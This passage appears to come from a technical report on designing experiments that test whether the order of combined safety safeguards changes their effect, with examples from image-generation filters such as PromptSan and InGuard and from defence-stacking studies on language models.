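Suppose the unprotected system produces 100 unsafe images, A alone leaves 20 of them and B alone leaves 30. If the two fail independently, together they should leave 20% of 30, or 6, in either order. If A before B does leave 6 but B before A leaves 15, then when B acts first, either B weakens A or A partly undoes B. Telling these two cases apart requires a run beyond the five versions, such as Suffix-then-Modify with the suffix protected from the edit.

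Every version should get the same prompts with the same starting noise, so that the comparison depends only on the requests whose results differ. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, A before B gives 50 unsafe images and B before A gives 70. If each order had its own prompts, the gap of 20 would be about 1.9 standard deviations and could be chance. Now suppose both orders get the same prompts and noise, and 45 requests give unsafe images in both, leaving 5 that do so only in the first order and 25 only in the second. If order made no difference, those 30 should split about evenly, and a gap of 20 would be 3.7 standard deviations.

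The experiment also needs to be repeated with new starting noise and, if one of the safeguards was trained, with a newly trained copy of that safeguard. Ten images from each of 100 prompts give a less precise estimate than one image from each of 1,000, because images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Harmless requests should go through the same five versions. Order mainly affects prompts that score near a classifier's threshold. Captions of everyday photographs mostly score far below it, so they will show little effect. RevGen, the benchmark that the Alibaba team built for *InGuard*, includes harder cases. Some of its harmless prompts ask for Patrick Star, who appears alongside the protected character SpongeBob, and others describe a round blue robot that resembles Doraemon.

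The version without safeguards is also needed here, because it shows what each harmless request would have produced. An experiment on order should report refusals and altered pictures separately, because one order may block a request that the other only changes. InGuard's benign disturbance figure combines refusals and alterations.

### Which versions the experiments ran

The table compares four experiments with this design. A is the safeguard that acts first in the usual order.

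| Experiment | A, B | None | A only | B only | A before B | B before A | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | PromptSan-Modify, PromptSan-Suffix | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | not for the combinations |
| Shin and colleagues | DUO, then SLD or SAFREE | for image similarity only | yes | no | yes | not possible | not separately |
| *InGuard* | Text classifier, SAGE | yes | no | flagged prompts only | yes, with the latent detector | no | yes |
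| Choi and Yoon | Embedding edit, guidance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Only the PromptSan experiment has all five versions. None of the four studies mentions running its safety tests more than once, and the Alibaba team and Choi and Yoon used seed 42 for every image.

Even the PromptSan comparison has a flaw, because PromptSan-Suffix has a gate in front of the suffix when used alone but not in the combinations. Comparing a combination with PromptSan-Suffix alone therefore mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of removing the gate. Comparing the two orders avoids this problem, because both treat the suffix the same way.

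The missing runs for DUO would take only 735 images. The original model would run on Shin and colleagues' 245 prompts three times, once with no safeguard, once with SLD and once with SAFREE. These runs would show how much of the weak result comes from erasure and how much from these particular prompts.

InGuard is harder to test because SAGE depends on the text classifier's grades, so reversing the two would change more than their order. If SAGE went first, it would have to remove all 34 concepts from every prompt. A sixth version could separate the effect of this change from the effect of order by keeping the classifier first but still making SAGE remove all 34 concepts from every prompt. The experimenter should also run each version with and without the latent detector, which can hide differences between orders.

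The number of versions to test grows quickly with the number of safeguards. Three safeguards that can act in any order give 16 versions, counting every order of every subset, and four give 65. Testing only pairs would require fewer tests, but it might miss interactions among larger sets. *Landseer* (2026), which tests combinations of defences for machine-learning models, treats interference caused by ordering as a separate outcome and looks for interference among five or more defences.

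### How the count changes the verdict

Xie and colleagues' totals include armpits, bellies, feet and male chests, which can be visible in an acceptable picture. The table below also gives two narrower counts of the same detections. The middle column includes only buttocks, female breasts and genitalia, and the last column includes only genitalia, as Schramowski and colleagues' count does.

| Safeguards | All eight categories | Buttocks, female breasts, genitalia | Genitalia only |
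|---|---|---|---|
| None | 659 | 338 | 22 |
| PromptSan-Modify | 43 | 21 | 2 |
| PromptSan-Suffix | 38 | 9 | 0 |
| Modify-then-Suffix | 47 | 11 | 3 |
| Suffix-then-Modify | 201 | 75 | 5 |

Modify-then-Suffix has slightly more detections in total than PromptSan-Modify alone (47 instead of 43), but fewer in the middle column, which leaves out the milder categories (11 instead of 21). Adding the suffix after the edit may therefore be useful despite the higher total. Detections in the milder categories rise from 22 to 36, mostly because armpit detections rise from 8 to 21. A safeguard that turns a nude figure into one in a sleeveless top would produce this pattern, although the counts alone aren't enough to confirm it.

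The improvement from 21 to 11 is only about 1.8 standard deviations if the detections are independent. Experimenters can also easily find a difference of that size by trying several ways of counting after seeing the results, so they should choose the categories beforehand.

The difference between the two orders is much better supported, and it is even larger in the middle column, where Suffix-then-Modify has almost seven times as many detections as Modify-then-Suffix. But in the last column, which counts only genitalia, the two orders have 5 and 3 detections. Such a narrow count avoids including acceptable images, but it leaves too few detections to show a clear effect of order.

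All three columns still count body parts. Counting unsafe images would be better, because one picture of several people would then count once, and each prompt would have a single outcome to compare between the orders.

### Test prompts

I2P is less precise than its wide use suggests. Human annotators relabelled all 4,703 of its prompts for *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, ICCV 2025). They judged 36.3% of the prompts to be safe or irrelevant to image safety, and put another 35.1% under copyright, a category that I2P doesn't have. They labelled only 122 prompts (2.6%) as sexual, compared with 17.7% under the original labels.

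This is a serious problem for tests of text classifiers, because a classifier that correctly passes a harmless prompt would appear to have missed a harmful one. It matters less for tests that score the images, because even a harmless prompt can lead to nudity. Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 289 detections of exposed female breasts from I2P, more than two for every prompt that the annotators called sexual, so some of the nudity probably came from the other prompts.

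Most I2P prompts provide no information about the effect of order in a nudity test, because they produce an image without nudity in every version. The number of prompts that produce nudity in at least one version is a better measure of the experiment's size than the full 4,703.

### Text classifiers and image judges

Jin and colleagues also tested text classifiers on 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 harmful ones, 2,000 of which came from an attack method. The results varied widely:

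| Text classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Azure Text Moderation | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| Google Text Moderation | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |

An effect of order measured with one of these classifiers may not hold for another. The keyword filter flags so few prompts that rewriting them before the check can't prevent many refusals. GPT-4o flags more than half of the harmless prompts, so a rewriter placed before it could prevent many refusals. The kind of harm also matters, since OpenAI's classifier caught 69.7% of the sexual prompts but only 5.1% of those involving copyright.

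The detectors that judge the finished images make errors as well, and these usually make two orders look more alike than they are. Let p be the true share of unsafe images, r the share of unsafe images that the detector catches, and f the share of safe images that it flags by mistake. The measured share is

m = r · p + f · (1 − p)

If r and f are the same for both orders, the measured difference between them is

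m₁ − m₂ = (r − f) · (p₁ − p₂)

In Jin and colleagues' tests, the image classifier Q16 caught 41.0% of unsafe images and flagged 6.4% of safe ones, so r − f is 0.35. With Q16, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two orders would appear as about 7 points. With GPT-4o, which caught 86.4% and flagged 2.9%, it would appear as about 17. Shin and colleagues used Q16 to score their violence results, as did Choi and Yoon. Jin and colleagues' rates cover many kinds of harm, so Q16 may do better on violence alone, but a small difference in its scores could still mean a larger real one.

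The formula fails if the detector's error rates differ between the two orders. For example, one order might leave mostly blurred or partly hidden nudity, which a detector misses more often. People should therefore check a sample of images from every version without knowing which version produced them.

The final score should also be based on the image rather than on whether a request got past the checks. Jin and colleagues ran 400 harmful prompts through a pipeline with GPT-4o-mini as the text classifier and a separate image checker. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an attack called DACA, 57.0% of the prompts got past both checks, but only 8.3% produced a harmful image. Human annotators put the figure at 8.0%. Most of the prompts that got through had apparently lost their harmful effect when the attack reworded them.

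### Detectors that both steer and score

A detector that steers generation should not also be used to evaluate the result. As with the PromptSan suffix, a low score may only mean that the safeguard was designed to lower it, and the test would wrongly count that as a success. In a test of order, this bias is likely to favour the order in which the steering safeguard acts last, because no later step changes the image.

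Choi and Yoon avoided this in their nudity tests by steering VESFlow with a detector from LAION and scoring the results with NudeNet. They also tried steering with NudeNet, and for that test they used LLaVA and GPT-4o, two language models that can process images, to score the results. VESFlow did about equally well with either steering detector. GPT-4o declined to score some of the unsafe images, and Choi and Yoon counted these as unsafe. Leaving them out would have removed some of the safeguard's clearest failures and made it look better.

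InGuard's evaluation has a milder version of the same problem. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus model labelled the RevGen prompts and images, and the team trained InGuard's classifiers on data from the same process. A classifier can learn the labeller's mistakes, which the test then counts as correct answers. When the team checked about 1,000 labelled images by hand, the labels were more than 98% accurate. That accuracy is good enough to compare InGuard with an unprotected model, but not to rank systems that all have safety rates of around 98%, because there could be as many labelling errors as remaining failures.

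### A larger test on language models

The most extensive experiment on order concerns language models. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness. All six change the model's weights, so "order" here means the order of training, as with successive concept erasures, not the order in which safeguards act on one request. The team applied every ordered pair of defences aimed at different risks to each of six models, which gave 24 combinations per model and 144 in total.

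The design includes all five versions for each pair. All combinations for a given model start from the same initial model M₀. The team measures the risks there, again after the first defence (M₁), and again after the second (M₂). If S is the risk that the first defence is meant to reduce, the relative regression rate is

RRR = [S(M₂) − S(M₁)] / [S(M₀) − S(M₁)]

A value of 0 means the second defence left the first one's protection intact, and 1 means it removed all of that protection. A negative value means the second defence reduced the risk further.

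One example uses the smaller of two Llama models. DPO trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and RMU makes it forget chosen information by disrupting its internal representation of that information. Safety risk is the share of 404 dangerous prompts that get a harmful answer. Privacy risk measures how well the model still predicts the text it should have forgotten.

| Defences | Safety risk | Privacy risk |
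|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6535 | 0.7043 |
| DPO only | 0.4670 | 0.7012 |
| RMU only | 0.6386 | 0.0722 |
| DPO, then RMU | 0.5248 | 0.0657 |
| RMU, then DPO | 0.5553 | 0.0358 |

When RMU follows DPO, safety risk rises from 0.4670 to 0.5248. The regression rate is 0.0578 / 0.1865 = 0.310, so RMU reverses almost a third of DPO's gain. When DPO follows RMU, privacy risk falls further, so the rate is negative, at −0.058.

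Applying RMU first ends with the higher safety risk, 0.5553 instead of 0.5248, even though these rates seem to favour that order. DPO lowers safety risk by 0.187 on the original model but by only 0.083 after RMU. The regression rate doesn't capture this effect of RMU on DPO because it measures only what the second defence does to the first. In the final risks, each order is better on one of the two measures.

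The rate can also make a large increase in risk look moderate. On the larger Qwen model, a safety defence called CAT lowered safety risk from 0.6807 to 0.0058, and a fairness defence then raised it to 0.2871. The regression rate is 0.417, although the share of dangerous prompts that the model answered harmfully rose from almost none to more than a quarter.

Meng and colleagues found a conflict in 57 of the 144 combinations, meaning that the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the first defence's protection. They trained each combination only once. Averaging the safety scores over three rounds of sampled answers reduces the randomness in the answers but not in the training. They therefore present the 57 conflicts as a description of these runs, not as an estimate of how often conflicts occur.

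Some patterns are consistent enough across models that chance is unlikely to explain them. When the team combined CAT with Unbias, which trains a model to unlearn stereotypes, applying CAT first gave lower final fairness risk on all six models and lower safety risk on four. The comparison between DPO and RMU covers only one Llama model, and its gap of 0.03 in safety risk might disappear if the team trained the models again.

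The team also tested whether the conflicts arise because the second defence moves the model's internal activations against the changes that supported the first. Among 11 selected cases, this happened in all eight where protection weakened and in none of the other three. They then repeated six conflicting combinations with a penalty on such opposing changes. For DPO followed by RMU, the regression rate fell from 0.310 to −0.053, while RMU kept 99.5% of its effect. Protecting the PromptSan suffix from the edit would be the same kind of test, because it would block the suspected cause without changing the order.

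The regression rate can also be calculated for PromptSan. In the full count, it is 0.26 for Suffix-then-Modify and 0.01 for Modify-then-Suffix. Counting only buttocks, female breasts and genitalia, it is 0.20 and −0.03. Both PromptSan methods target nudity, so their final counts can be compared on a single scale, unlike the final risks for DPO and RMU.
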